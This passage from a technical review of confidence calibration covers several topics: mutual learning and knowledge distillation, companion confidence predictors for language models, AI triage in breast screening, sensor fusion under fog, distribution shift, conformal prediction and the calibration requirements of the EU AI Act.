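Two ResNet-32s reached 71.45% and 71.36% accuracy on CIFAR-100, compared with 70.87% and 70.83% for mutual learning and 68.73% for a network trained alone. Across all the groups and datasets, the average gain over mutual learning was 0.59 points. The choice of teacher accounts for only part of the gain. Without the feature loss and altered images, the first ResNet-32 reached 71.13%, 0.26 points above mutual learning.

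Shi and colleagues give no error bars, and their ImageNet results are hard to interpret. They list ResNet-32 as having 0.47 million parameters and report that it reaches 72.86% accuracy on ImageNet when trained alone. A ResNet-18 with 11.7 million parameters usually reaches only about 70%, so they may have used a larger version of ResNet-32 for ImageNet.

The main results cover accuracy but not calibration. The rule for choosing the teacher favours confident networks, which is a reason to expect overconfidence. Suppose two networks classify every image in a batch correctly, one at confidence 0.95 and the other at 0.999. Their losses are 0.051 and 0.001, so the more confident network becomes the teacher and raises the other's confidence. Mutual learning would also pull the more confident network down by an equal amount, but this method does not. The altered images might reduce the overconfidence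 by making the training data harder to fit, but only a measurement could show by how much.

### Different feature objectives for a large and a small network

*Asymmetric Decision-Making in Online Knowledge Distillation* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) trains a large teacher network and a small student network together from scratch. The two match each other's predictions, as in mutual learning. The method also compares their features at each location in the image, using a similarity $S$ that is 1 if the two feature vectors point in the same direction.

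Normally, each network averages its features over all locations before classifying the image. Asymmetric Decision-Making adds a second classification with a weighted average. The weights are

$$\text{student: } \frac{1+S}{1+\bar S}, \qquad \text{teacher: } \frac{1-S}{1-\bar S},$$

where $\bar S$ is the average similarity over the image. Suppose an image has four locations with similarities 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1. The student's weights are 1.27, 1.13, 0.87 and 0.73, and the teacher's are 0.2, 0.6, 1.4 and 1.8. The student therefore concentrates on the parts of the image where the two already agree, which tend to show the main object, while the teacher concentrates on what the student has not yet learned.

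The student also learns to copy the teacher's features, but the teacher doesn't copy the student's. With a ResNet-34 teacher and a ResNet-18 student on ImageNet, the student's accuracy was 71.43% when only it copied features. When both networks did, its accuracy was 71.12%, the same as in mutual learning without feature copying. This may help explain why Zhang and colleagues lost most of the benefit of mutual learning when they made two MobileNets' features similar.

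The full method brought the ResNet-18 to 71.59%, compared with 70.16% for training alone. The largest gain over mutual learning in the CIFAR-100 tests was for a small MobileNet, from 66.69% to 68.10%. The larger network doesn't always benefit. On ImageNet, a ResNet-18 teaching a small MobileNet reached 69.00% with mutual learning and 69.66% with Asymmetric Decision-Making, both below the 70.43% it reached when trained alone.

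Chen and colleagues also assigned random labels to half of the CIFAR-100 training images. The small MobileNet then reached 32.78% accuracy alone, 50.04% with mutual learning and 51.77% with their method. Evidently, a peer can protect a network from wrong labels, but the larger network benefited much less, rising from 58.29% alone to 59.34%.

Chen and colleagues' evidence on calibration is a pair of calibration curves for one student on CIFAR-100. They say the curves show better calibration than mutual learning, but they report no ECE. The two added classifications use cross-entropy with the ordinary labels, so they don't limit confidence. A variant intended to prevent overconfidence mixes the teacher's label with its own earlier prediction, but Chen and colleagues report only the variant's accuracy.

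### An overconfident teacher

None of these experiments varies how well calibrated a peer is. Kim, Park and colleagues (2025) varied the calibration of already trained teachers in *The Role of Teacher Calibration in Knowledge Distillation*. They distilled 17 different CIFAR-100 networks into two kinds of student and measured each teacher's calibration with a form of classwise-ECE that uses equal-mass bins. The teacher's calibration error accounted for 92% of the variation in accuracy ($R^2$) for one kind of student and 90% for the other, while the teacher's accuracy accounted for only 68% and 56%.

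Teachers with different architectures differ in many other ways, so this correlation doesn't prove that calibration matters. Kim and colleagues' second experiment is more convincing because it divided the teacher's logits by 1.5, which changed only its confidence and not its accuracy. With standard distillation, student accuracy rose by 0.13 to 2.17 points in ten of eleven CIFAR-100 pairs and fell by 0.16 points in the other. On ImageNet, a MobileNet reached 68.87% without a teacher, 68.58% with an ordinary ResNet-50 teacher, and 71.55% with the same teacher with its logits divided.

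Standard distillation already divides both networks' logits by a temperature, which is 4 here for CIFAR-100. This doesn't correct overconfidence, because a student that matches the teacher perfectly learns the same logits. First dividing the teacher's logits alone by 1.5 teaches the student smaller logits, so its predictions are less confident. Kim and colleagues measured the effect on calibration for two teacher-student pairs.

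| Teacher and student | Teacher's ECE | Student's ECE | Student's accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-32x4, ShuffleNetV1 | 9.3% | 16.9% | 72.69% |
| The same, teacher softened | 2.9% | 8.7% | 73.66% |
| WRN-40-2, WRN-16-2 | 11.2% | 11.1% | 75.33% |
| The same, teacher softened | 3.0% | 3.6% | 75.85% |

In the first pair, softening raised the teacher's classwise error from 0.081 to 0.131, but the student still improved. The harm therefore seems to come from overconfidence rather than from calibration error in general. Kim and colleagues explain this by treating an overconfident teacher's prediction as a mixture of a calibrated prediction and the label. If the mixture is 80% label, and the student weights the teacher and the label equally, the student's target is 90% label, so the teacher adds little information beyond the label itself.

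### Why accurate probabilities make better targets

*SGD-Based Knowledge Distillation with Bayesian Teachers* (Morad, Shlezinger and Eldar, 2026) analyses how a teacher's probabilities affect the student's training. Suppose 80% of scans with a certain appearance show pneumonia, and the student already gives pneumonia a probability of 0.8, so its prediction should stop changing. When it trains on labels, the gradient on the pneumonia logit is −0.2 for scans that show pneumonia and +0.8 for those that don't. These gradients average to zero, but their variance is 0.16, and each one still moves the weights. If a teacher gives 0.8 for every such scan, the gradient is always zero.

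The theory turns this into a bound on the distance between the student's weights $\theta_t$ after $t$ steps and the best weights $\theta^*$. With the true probabilities as targets,

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\theta_t - \theta^*\|^2 \le (1 - \alpha\mu)^t\, \|\theta_0 - \theta^*\|^2,$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\mu$ describes how steeply the loss rises away from its minimum. The bound shrinks to zero. With labels, a further term remains, however long training lasts. With a teacher whose probabilities contain random errors, the remaining term is proportional to the variance of those errors. If the teacher's figure for pneumonia varies around 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the gradient's variance is 0.01, still far below the 0.16 from labels.

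The proofs assume that the loss has a much simpler shape than a deep network's and that the student can represent the true probabilities exactly. They also assume that the teacher's errors average to zero, which rules out an overconfident teacher. A teacher that always gives pneumonia a probability of 0.95 produces a gradient of −0.15 on every scan, so the student moves steadily away from 0.8.

Morad and colleagues describe a teacher as well calibrated when its predictions are close to the true probabilities, but the teacher also needs refinement, or it can't teach the student to tell scans apart.

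Morad and colleagues tested Bayesian teachers with 12 pairs of networks on CIFAR-100. In all 12, students of Bayesian teachers were more accurate than students of ordinary teachers, by 0.8 to 4.3 points, although the Bayesian teachers were often only about 0.3 points more accurate than the ordinary ones. Converting ordinary teachers into Bayesian ones after training lowered the teachers' accuracy by about half a point, but 11 of the 12 students still improved. For each pair and kind of teacher, they report the best of six settings, averaged over five runs, and picking the best may slightly inflate the accuracies. The main comparison covers the students' accuracy and how much it fluctuated late in training, but not their calibration.

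### What this suggests about a miscalibrated peer

If these results carry over to mutual learning, an overconfident peer should teach little beyond the labels and pass on its overconfidence. A somewhat underconfident peer might do less harm, because training on the labels pushes confidence up. That fits the idea that Diff-DML benefits from an auxiliary network whose predictions stay soft.

But all these teachers were fixed. In mutual learning, a change to one network's predictions alters the other, which then alters the first. This feedback could make softening more useful than it is in ordinary distillation. Suppose there are two classes, and each network learns equally from the label and from its peer's prediction softened at $T = 1.5$. If both networks give the correct class 0.999, the peer's softened prediction is 0.990 and the target is 0.995, so training lowers their confidence. If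 both could fit each image freely, they would settle at 0.915, whereas mutual learning without softening would take both to 1. They would settle there because 0.915 softens to 0.83, and the average of 0.83 and 1 is again 0.915.

This limit would be the same for a clear image and a blurred one, so $T$ would need tuning, much like the strength of label smoothing. The softening must also apply only to the peer's prediction. Bayesian mutual learning applies a temperature of 3 to both networks on CIFAR-100, so the KL term is still zero whenever they agree and doesn't limit their confidence. Kim and colleagues don't test softened peers that train together, so this remains a prediction.

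### A separate confidence predictor for language models

Ma and colleagues trained a language model's answers and its stated confidence with separate rewards, but both rewards changed the same weights. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (Ni, Bi and colleagues, 2026) uses a second, much smaller network for the confidence, in a method called Companion Confidence Calibration (CoCal).

During reinforcement learning, the language model writes several answers to each question, and a program checks whether each is right. CoCal saves these results along with the model's internal state for each answer. The companion, a four-layer network, takes this state as input and outputs a confidence between 0 and 1. It learns by minimising the Brier score, with a target of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

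The method is meant to work alongside training, but Ni and colleagues trained the companion afterwards by replaying the saved answers in their original order, which took about 15 seconds. The next table gives averages for Qwen3-8B over five sets of mathematics problems.

| Source of confidence | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model states its confidence | 60.2% | 0.339 | 0.723 |
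| Agreement among ten answers | 63.8% | 0.129 | 0.904 |
| One reward for answer and confidence (RLCR) | 53.9% | 0.105 | 0.857 |
| Ma and colleagues' separate rewards | 58.8% | 0.139 | 0.831 |
| Predictor trained on new answers from the finished model | 63.8% | 0.120 | 0.872 |
| CoCal | 63.8% | 0.096 | 0.896 |

CoCal doesn't affect the model's accuracy, because the language model never learns from the companion. Ma and colleagues' method was 5 points less accurate than the plain reward here, although it matched the plain reward's accuracy in their own tests. Using agreement among ten answers as the confidence score ranked correct answers above wrong ones slightly better than CoCal did, but it took 3.2 seconds per question, compared with 0.37 for CoCal.

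The differences in ECE are uncertain because each problem set provides at most 500 answers, and with 300 answers even a perfectly calibrated predictor could have an ECE of about 0.05. But CoCal did fairly consistently better than the predictor trained on new answers, with lower ECE and higher AUROC in seven of eight comparisons with equal amounts of training data. It also avoided 14 hours of generating new answers.

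The advantage was clearer on factual questions, which the companion had not trained on. A second version of CoCal had the lowest ECE on these, at 0.104, compared with 0.176 for the predictor trained on new answers, 0.354 for RLCR and 0.483 for Ma and colleagues' method. Ni and colleagues suggest that CoCal transfers better because its training data include mistakes from early in training that a finished model no longer makes.

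Part of the low ECE may come from how the second version sets its targets. The target for a right answer is the share of the model's answers to that question that were right, and the target for a wrong answer is 0. If the model answers a question correctly 60% of the time, the average target is $0.6 \times 0.6 = 0.36$, so the companion learns to be underconfident. This helps when the companion would otherwise be overconfident on new questions, but it can overcorrect. On WebQuestions, one of the factual sets, the model was right 57% of the time and the companion's average confidence was 0.44.

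CoCal's companion network learns only from whether the language model's answers were right. Many of those answers are wrong, so the companion's loss rises if it becomes too confident. In mutual learning, by contrast, a peer learns partly from another network's predictions, so two peers can become overconfident together. The companion can't make the language model more accurate. It is closer to temperature scaling, but because it uses the model's internal state, it can change which answers receive the highest confidence. It requires access to that state, which users of many commercial models don't have, and it doesn't change the confidence the model states in its own answers.

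## What calibrated confidence can and cannot do in safety-critical systems

In a working system, software compares a network's confidence with a threshold to decide, for example, whether to accept the output, pass the case to a person, or give more weight to another sensor. The hospital's 0.98 rule is a simple version. The largest real-world tests of such rules come from breast screening, where many countries require two radiologists to read each mammogram but radiologists are in short supply.

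### Mammograms that no radiologist reads

Verboom and colleagues, whose study is the subject of RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025), tested a rule on 41,469 past screening exams from Utrecht. (RSNA is the Radiological Society of North America.) The rule works as follows:

1. The network gives each exam a probability of cancer and a measure of how uncertain that probability is.
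2. If the uncertainty is high, two radiologists read the exam as usual.
3. If it is low and the probability is below a threshold, the exam counts as normal and no radiologist sees it.
4. If it is low and the probability is above the threshold, the clinic recalls the woman for further tests.

They chose the thresholds on half of the data and tested them on the other half, which came from different women. The network alone decided 38% of the exams. Per 1,000 exams, the rule would have recalled 23.6 women and found 6.6 cancers, compared with 23.9 and 6.7 for two radiologists. The AUROC for telling cancers from normal exams was 0.96 where the network was certain and 0.87 where it was not, so the uncertainty measure identified the exams on which the network was more reliable.

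The rule would have missed one cancer that the radiologists had found, because the network classified the exam as normal with certainty and no radiologist would have seen it. One of the two radiologists had also scored the exam as normal, so it was not an easy case. A rule that refers only uncertain cases can't catch a confident error like this one.

A rule can also use a simple ranking. cancer.fr's *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026) reports a prospective Spanish trial in which 31,301 women each had their exam read both by two radiologists and by a partly automatic procedure. According to Diagnostic Imaging (2026), the AI system scored each exam from 1 to 10, and exams scoring 1 to 7, about 70% of the total, counted as normal without a radiologist. Two radiologists read the rest with AI support. The partly automatic procedure cut the radiologists'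 workload by 63.6% and raised cancers found from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000 women, but it increased recalls by 14.8%, which exceeded the trial's limit.

This rule needs cancers to rank high and the cut-off score to keep indicating the same level of suspicion. It doesn't need calibration in the strict sense, because a score from 1 to 10 is not a probability. The effect of the procedure depended on the type of machine: the recall rate rose for ordinary digital mammograms but stayed stable for tomosynthesis, which builds a three-dimensional image.

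Cancers that screening misses often appear before the next appointment, so these "interval cancers" are the best check for cancers that a system confidently missed. HealthDay's *AI supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026) describes a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it. The trial tested the whole procedure, so it can't show how much the quality of the AI system's scores contributed to the result.

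The fallback can also be a larger model. *Foundations of Reliable Inference* (Huang, 2026) describes a system in which a small model on a local device handles an input only if its decision is likely to match that of a large model in the cloud. Otherwise, it sends the input to the large model. This guards against the small model's errors but not the large model's.

### Driving when a sensor becomes unreliable

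A car often combines several sensors instead of choosing between them. Suppose the camera measures the distance to the car ahead as 40 m and the radar measures it as 44 m. Each sensor also reports its typical error as a standard deviation $\sigma$. If the errors are independent and average to zero, the best combination weights each distance in proportion to $1/\sigma^2$. Suppose the radar's typical error is 2 m in any weather, and the camera's is 1 m in clear air but 5 m in fog. The next table shows the result in fog (the figures are made up).

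| Error the camera states | Weight on the camera | Combined distance | Error the system states | Actual error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 m | 80% | 40.8 m | 0.9 m | 4.0 m |
| 5 m | 14% | 43.4 m | 1.9 m | 1.9 m |
| Camera switched off | 0% | 44.0 m | 2.0 m | 2.0 m |

If the camera's stated error is still its clear-weather value, the combined estimate is twice as inaccurate as the radar alone, yet the system treats it as more accurate than either sensor. With the correct error, the camera improves the estimate slightly. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) recommends increasing a degraded sensor's stated uncertainty and using "health scores" to shift weight to the other sensors, since rain, fog and snow impair cameras and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) before radar.

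*RAF* (2026) found a similar effect in 3D object detectors. Adding a camera to systems that already combined lidar and radar improved results in normal weather, but in bad weather it helped little or made them worse. These systems combine learned features rather than distance estimates, so miscalibration in the narrow sense may not be the cause. *RAF* still uses a similar remedy, weighting the camera's features by how reliable they are.

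Confidence scores also give no warning when a detector misses an object entirely. A detector draws boxes around the objects it finds, gives each box a confidence and discards boxes below a threshold. If it draws no box around a pedestrian in fog, it produces no low confidence to trigger a fallback. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) discusses two relevant earlier tests. In one, Oksuz and colleagues trained a detector on one set of road images and tested it on another, and most of its errors were missed objects. In the other, Kuzucu and colleagues corrected a detector's confidences with isotonic regression, which replaces each confidence with a fitted value while keeping their order. This improved calibration on images with artificial fog, but the detector still located objects less accurately than in clear images. Both tests used thresholds tuned on familiar data, so neither method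 guarantees how many objects a car will miss in fog.

Methods that calibrate image classifiers don't always work for detectors. *Query2Uncertainty* (2026) tested three-dimensional detectors on nuScenes, a driving dataset with ten kinds of object, including many small ones such as traffic cones. Ensembles remained about as badly calibrated as a single uncorrected detector, even after changes to their size and how they merged boxes. Two training methods designed for two-dimensional images also did little to improve calibration. A modified form of temperature scaling corrected the stated uncertainty in the boxes' position and size better than the ordinary form in almost all cases.

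### Calibration is not error detection

A rule that refers uncertain cases depends on the network being less confident when it is wrong than when it is right. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction*, tested whether training methods that improve calibration also help separate errors from correct answers. The next table shows their results for a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, averaged over three runs. "Errors that pass" again uses the threshold that 95% of correct predictions pass. The last column averages the error rate among accepted predictions over all possible thresholds.

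| Training | ECE | AUROC | Errors that pass | Average error rate when accepted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cross-entropy | 4.14% | 90.8% | 45.0% | 0.99% |
| Mixup | 2.97% | 86.9% | 41.2% | 1.51% |
| Label smoothing | – | 81.9% | 44.8% | 2.45% |
| Focal loss | 1.60% | 90.7% | 45.9% | 1.07% |
| Flat minima | 0.50% | 93.8% | 39.5% | 0.56% |

Focal loss removed more than half of the ECE but left the AUROC unchanged. Mixup lowered both. Label smoothing lowered the AUROC by 9 points, although about as many errors passed the 95% threshold as with cross-entropy. It must therefore do most of its harm at stricter thresholds, where more errors rank among the most confident predictions. A hospital that wants very few unnoticed errors would use such a threshold.

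Temperature scaling hardly improved the AUROC, even when Zhu and colleagues chose the temperature on the test data.

Like Singh and colleagues, they suggest that the training methods do harm by lowering all confidences. They add that this erases information about which images are hard. As evidence, they show that mixup and label smoothing raise the ECE computed on correct predictions alone. The AUROC is better evidence than this ECE. Correct predictions are 100% accurate by definition, so their ECE is just one minus their average confidence, and it would be above zero even for a perfectly calibrated network.

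The effect on error detection varies in size. On ImageNet the harm was small. The AUROC of a ResNet-18 was 85.9% with cross-entropy, 85.1% with label smoothing and 84.8% with focal loss. In tests by Singh and colleagues, label smoothing lowered the AUROC from 92.5% to 82.4% on CIFAR-10, much as Zhu and colleagues found, but only from 85.5% to 85.1% on STL-10, another set of photographs in ten classes. Liu and colleagues later found that MMCE and focal loss with MDCA slightly improved the AUROC on CIFAR-10. A method that improves calibration may therefore harm error detection, help it or leave it unchanged, so developers have to measure both.

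The last row of the table shows that AUROC and ECE can improve together. Zhu and colleagues looked for flat minima by averaging the weights from several points in training and by training the network to keep a low loss under the worst small change to its weights. On CIFAR-100, the combination raised the ResNet's AUROC from 85.0% to 87.2% and cut its ECE from 15.7% to 3.4%. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, AUROC was 84.7% with the combination and 79.5% with cross-entropy.

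This result is relevant to mutual learning because Zhang and colleagues argued that training with peer networks also leads to flatter minima. Flatter minima could explain why Diff-DML separated errors from correct predictions better than ordinary training did, although nobody has measured the flatness of its networks. The result also suggests an alternative that takes less compute, since neither of the two techniques needs a second network.

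Even with the best method in the table, about 40% of errors passed the 95% confidence threshold. On CIFAR-100, the share was above 60%. A stricter threshold would catch more of these errors, but it would also refer more correct predictions.

### New hospitals, scanners and weather

Developers fit a temperature or a threshold on data from one place and time. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, show what can happen when a system is used at a later time. They tested Google's mammography system at two London screening services in late 2023 and early 2024, without letting it affect any woman's care. They had set its thresholds on data from around 2016.

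| | Service 1, AI | Service 1, radiologist | Service 2, AI | Service 2, radiologist |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recall rate, original threshold | 11.3% | 3.8% | 12.3% | 5.3% |
| Recall rate, adjusted threshold | 6.7% | 4.7% | 10.0% | 4.7% |

With the original threshold, the system would have recalled two to three times as many women as the first radiologist did. After about two weeks, Kelly and colleagues adjusted the threshold to bring the system's recall rate to at most 2 percentage points above the radiologist's. The new threshold met this target at the first service but not at the second.

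The AUROC was 0.98 in both the old and the new data, so the system ranked breasts with cancer above healthy ones equally well in both, but the same score no longer corresponded to the same risk. Newer equipment may be part of the reason. In the older data, the system recalled 10.9% of women whose images came from a newer model of one manufacturer's machine and 6.3% of those whose images came from the older model. The radiologists' behaviour and the mix of women had also changed.

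Kelly and colleagues suggest that calibration might make it easier to choose thresholds at different sites, because the system's scores are not accurate probabilities of disease. But a correction fitted on the 2016 data could have failed in the same way as the threshold. To fit a new correction, a hospital needs recent cases with known outcomes, which are slow to collect in screening because some cancers appear only years later. Kelly and colleagues therefore had to adjust the threshold using the recall rate alone.

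Accuracy also varies between screening programmes. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* combines many studies and finds an average AUROC of about 0.89, but estimates that a new study could find a value anywhere from 0.73 to 0.96. It concludes that a new programme can't assume the average applies to it without local validation.

When a shift changes only how common each class is, a formula can correct a calibrated network's probabilities exactly. Suppose the network gives a scan a 10% probability of cancer in a population where 1% of people have it, and a specialist clinic where 4% have it starts to use the network. If scans with cancer look the same in both places, and so do scans without it, only the odds of cancer before seeing the scan change, from 0.01/0.99 to 0.04/0.96, a factor of 4.1. The odds for this scan rise by the same factor, from 0.11 to 0.46, which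 gives a probability of 31%. No such formula applies when a new scanner or fog changes the images themselves.

Ovadia and colleagues published an early comparison of calibration methods under distribution shift in 2019, and Zhu and colleagues report that the methods generally did worse on shifted data. Later tests had similar results. In *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026), a network trained to read digits from two datasets had an ECE of 1.54% on those datasets but 16.2% on a third. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested 16 models on satellite images, with temperatures fitted on clear ones. Temperature scaling improved calibration on clear images but did not help under heavy artificial cloud, where average ECE went from 0.400 to 0.403 for models pretrained on satellite images and from 0.241 to 0.251 for those pretrained on general images. Ensembles helped only partly. A classifier based on Gaussian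 processes, which tend to give less confident predictions far from the training data, was the least overconfident under cloud but worse calibrated on clear images.

*Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a survey of object detectors, points out that a shift between training and deployment data can make a detector overconfident for one kind or size of object and underconfident for another. A single temperature can't correct both errors. The shift can also damage calibration even when developers have matched the detector's internal features across the two sets of data.

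### Corrections that try to anticipate a shift

*Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) describes several methods intended to improve on ordinary temperature scaling. Tomani and colleagues randomly altered the held-out images before fitting the correction, which helps only if the alterations resemble the later shift. Yu and colleagues trained a model to predict the right temperature for each kind of data, which requires labelled examples of several kinds in advance. Density-Aware Calibration measures how far an image's internal features lie from those of familiar images and adjusts the temperature accordingly. It needs no examples of the shift, but it can't help if the network represents an unfamiliar image much like a familiar one. The study reports that most tests use artificial corruptions and recommends more tests on real shifts.

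*DA-Cal* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) addresses networks that label every pixel of an image, for example as road or pedestrian, when developers have labelled images from one domain but only unlabelled images from the new one. Usually, a teacher network labels the new images, and the main network trains on the teacher's most likely class for each pixel. Li and colleagues add a small network that predicts a separate temperature for each pixel. To train it without labels from the new domain, they take one trial training step on the teacher's temperature-scaled probabilities and check whether the step improves the main network on a mixture of labelled and teacher-labelled images. They report better calibration and labelling in the new domain, with no extra computation when the network is in use.

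Their theoretical argument for this is weaker. They claim that a perfectly calibrated teacher's probabilities and its most likely class give the same average loss when used as targets, so any difference in practice reveals miscalibration. This would be true if the label were sampled from the probabilities, but here the label is always the most likely class. Suppose the teacher correctly gives road a probability of 0.7 and pavement 0.3, and the student agrees. The loss is 0.61 with the probabilities as the target and 0.36 with "road" as the target. The two targets therefore train the student differently even when calibration is perfect, so the evidence for the method has to come from its experiments.

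### Patient groups and rare classes

As with the lung-surgery patients, calibration can fail for a small group even on familiar data. Suppose a hospital tests a network on 10,000 scans, and 200 of them show a faint shadow. The network gives each of those 200 a 0.99 probability of being healthy, but 10% of them show a tumour, so it misses 20 tumours instead of the 2 its confidences imply.

The gap of 0.09 on 2% of the scans adds at most 0.18 percentage points to the ECE. The ECE varies by about that much by chance between test sets of this size, so nobody would notice the gap in the average. But all 200 scans pass the 0.98 threshold. The unnoticed errors cost 1,000 units, at 50 units each, while sending the 200 scans to a radiologist would have cost 200.

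Kelly and colleagues measured calibration separately in each group and found no worrying differences at the thresholds they used, although the system tended to overestimate the risk for Asian women and for women aged 50 to 59, mainly at higher thresholds. Small numbers of cancers limit such checks. There were 21 cancers among the 1,132 women of mixed ethnicity, too few to reliably compare how many the system and the radiologists found.

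They estimate that a useful comparison needs 150 to 200 screen-detected cancers per group, or about 10,000 to 15,000 exams. That may be too few exams, because screening found 876 cancers among the 115,973 women in their main dataset, and at that rate 150 cancers would take about 20,000 exams. The London services contributed 9,266 exams in roughly two months, so a group that makes up a tenth of the women would need about three and a half years to reach that number, and the scanners may have changed again by then.

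Referral rules can also affect groups unequally even when calibration is good. In the Utrecht study, the network was more often uncertain about younger women with dense breasts. Two radiologists would have read these women's exams more often, so most of the saved work would have come from other women.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives up on a probability for each case and offers a different guarantee. It outputs a set of classes that contains the correct one with a chosen frequency, such as 90%. One version works as follows for the chest X-rays:

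1. Take 99 labelled scans that the network has not trained on.
2. For each scan, compute a score of one minus the probability the network gave to the correct class. A high score means that the network did badly.
3. Sort the scores and take the 90th smallest. Suppose it is 0.85.
4. For a new scan, output every class whose score would be at most 0.85, which means every class with a probability of at least 0.15.

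| Pneumonia | Healthy | Tumour | Output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.84 | 0.11 | 0.04 | Pneumonia |
| 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.12 | Pneumonia or healthy |
| 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.28 | Any of the three |

The guarantee follows from ranking the new scan's score, computed with its true class, among the other 99. If the new scan comes from the same source as the old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places (ignoring ties). It takes one of the first 90 with probability 0.90, and the output contains the true class exactly when it does. The assumption about the source is called exchangeability, meaning that the order in which the scans arrive carries no information.

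This argument holds even if the network is poorly calibrated or inaccurate. If the network is overconfident, it gives some correct classes very low probabilities, so the 90th score rises and the sets grow. Huang points out that poor models tend to produce uninformative sets. In the extreme case, every set contains all three classes, which makes it right 100% of the time but useless to the doctor.

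A doctor might not expect that the 90% is an average over scans and need not hold for each group of patients. If the sets contain the right class for only 27% of the tenth of patients who once had lung surgery, but for 97% of the rest, the average is still 90%. Running the procedure separately for the surgery group would fix this, if the hospital has enough labelled scans from that group.

The guarantee also doesn't apply separately to the scans a hospital would accept automatically. Suppose the hospital accepts the 700 of 1,000 scans whose sets contain a single class. About 100 of the 1,000 sets exclude the right class. If all of those are among the 700, about 14% of the accepted scans are misclassified. Calibrated confidence is better suited to this use, because at most 2% of predictions at 0.98 or more should be wrong. But this holds only to the extent that the network is calibrated, which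 the hospital can check only approximately, whereas the conformal guarantee holds on average for any network.

Finally, the average is also taken over which 99 scans the hospital happened to use. If many hospitals followed the procedure, about 15% would get sets that contain the right class less than 87% of the time. Huang's thesis develops a stricter method for risks such as the share of a region that a network fails to outline in a medical image. It keeps the risk below a limit with a chosen probability, such as 80%, over the choice of calibration data. In his tests, the method that controls only the average exceeded the limit more often than the stricter one.

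All these guarantees depend on exchangeability. If the 99 scans come from an old scanner and the new scan from a new one, the new scan's score is no longer equally likely to take every rank, and the 90% guarantee may fail, just as a temperature or threshold does.

### What the rules ask for

The EU's AI Act sets requirements for systems it classes as high-risk, which include many medical devices. Article 15 requires "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" throughout a system's life, and developers must declare "the levels of accuracy and the relevant accuracy metrics" in the instructions for use. The article doesn't mention calibration, though it is arguably a "relevant accuracy metric" for a system that refers cases based on confidence. A developer could therefore declare a network's accuracy correctly without revealing that its confidences are far too high. Article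 13 requires the instructions to describe performance for specific groups of people where appropriate, which could reveal some failures within groups.

Rules for medical devices also have to allow thresholds to change when needed. Kelly and colleagues call for continuous monitoring, supported by predetermined change control plans, in which a manufacturer describes in advance which changes it intends to make to a device and how it will test them, so that it doesn't need a new approval for each one. Such a plan could cover a change like the threshold adjustment in London. Kelly and colleagues expect such adjustments to compensate for moderate drift, but say large changes in how clinics take the images may require retraining the network.
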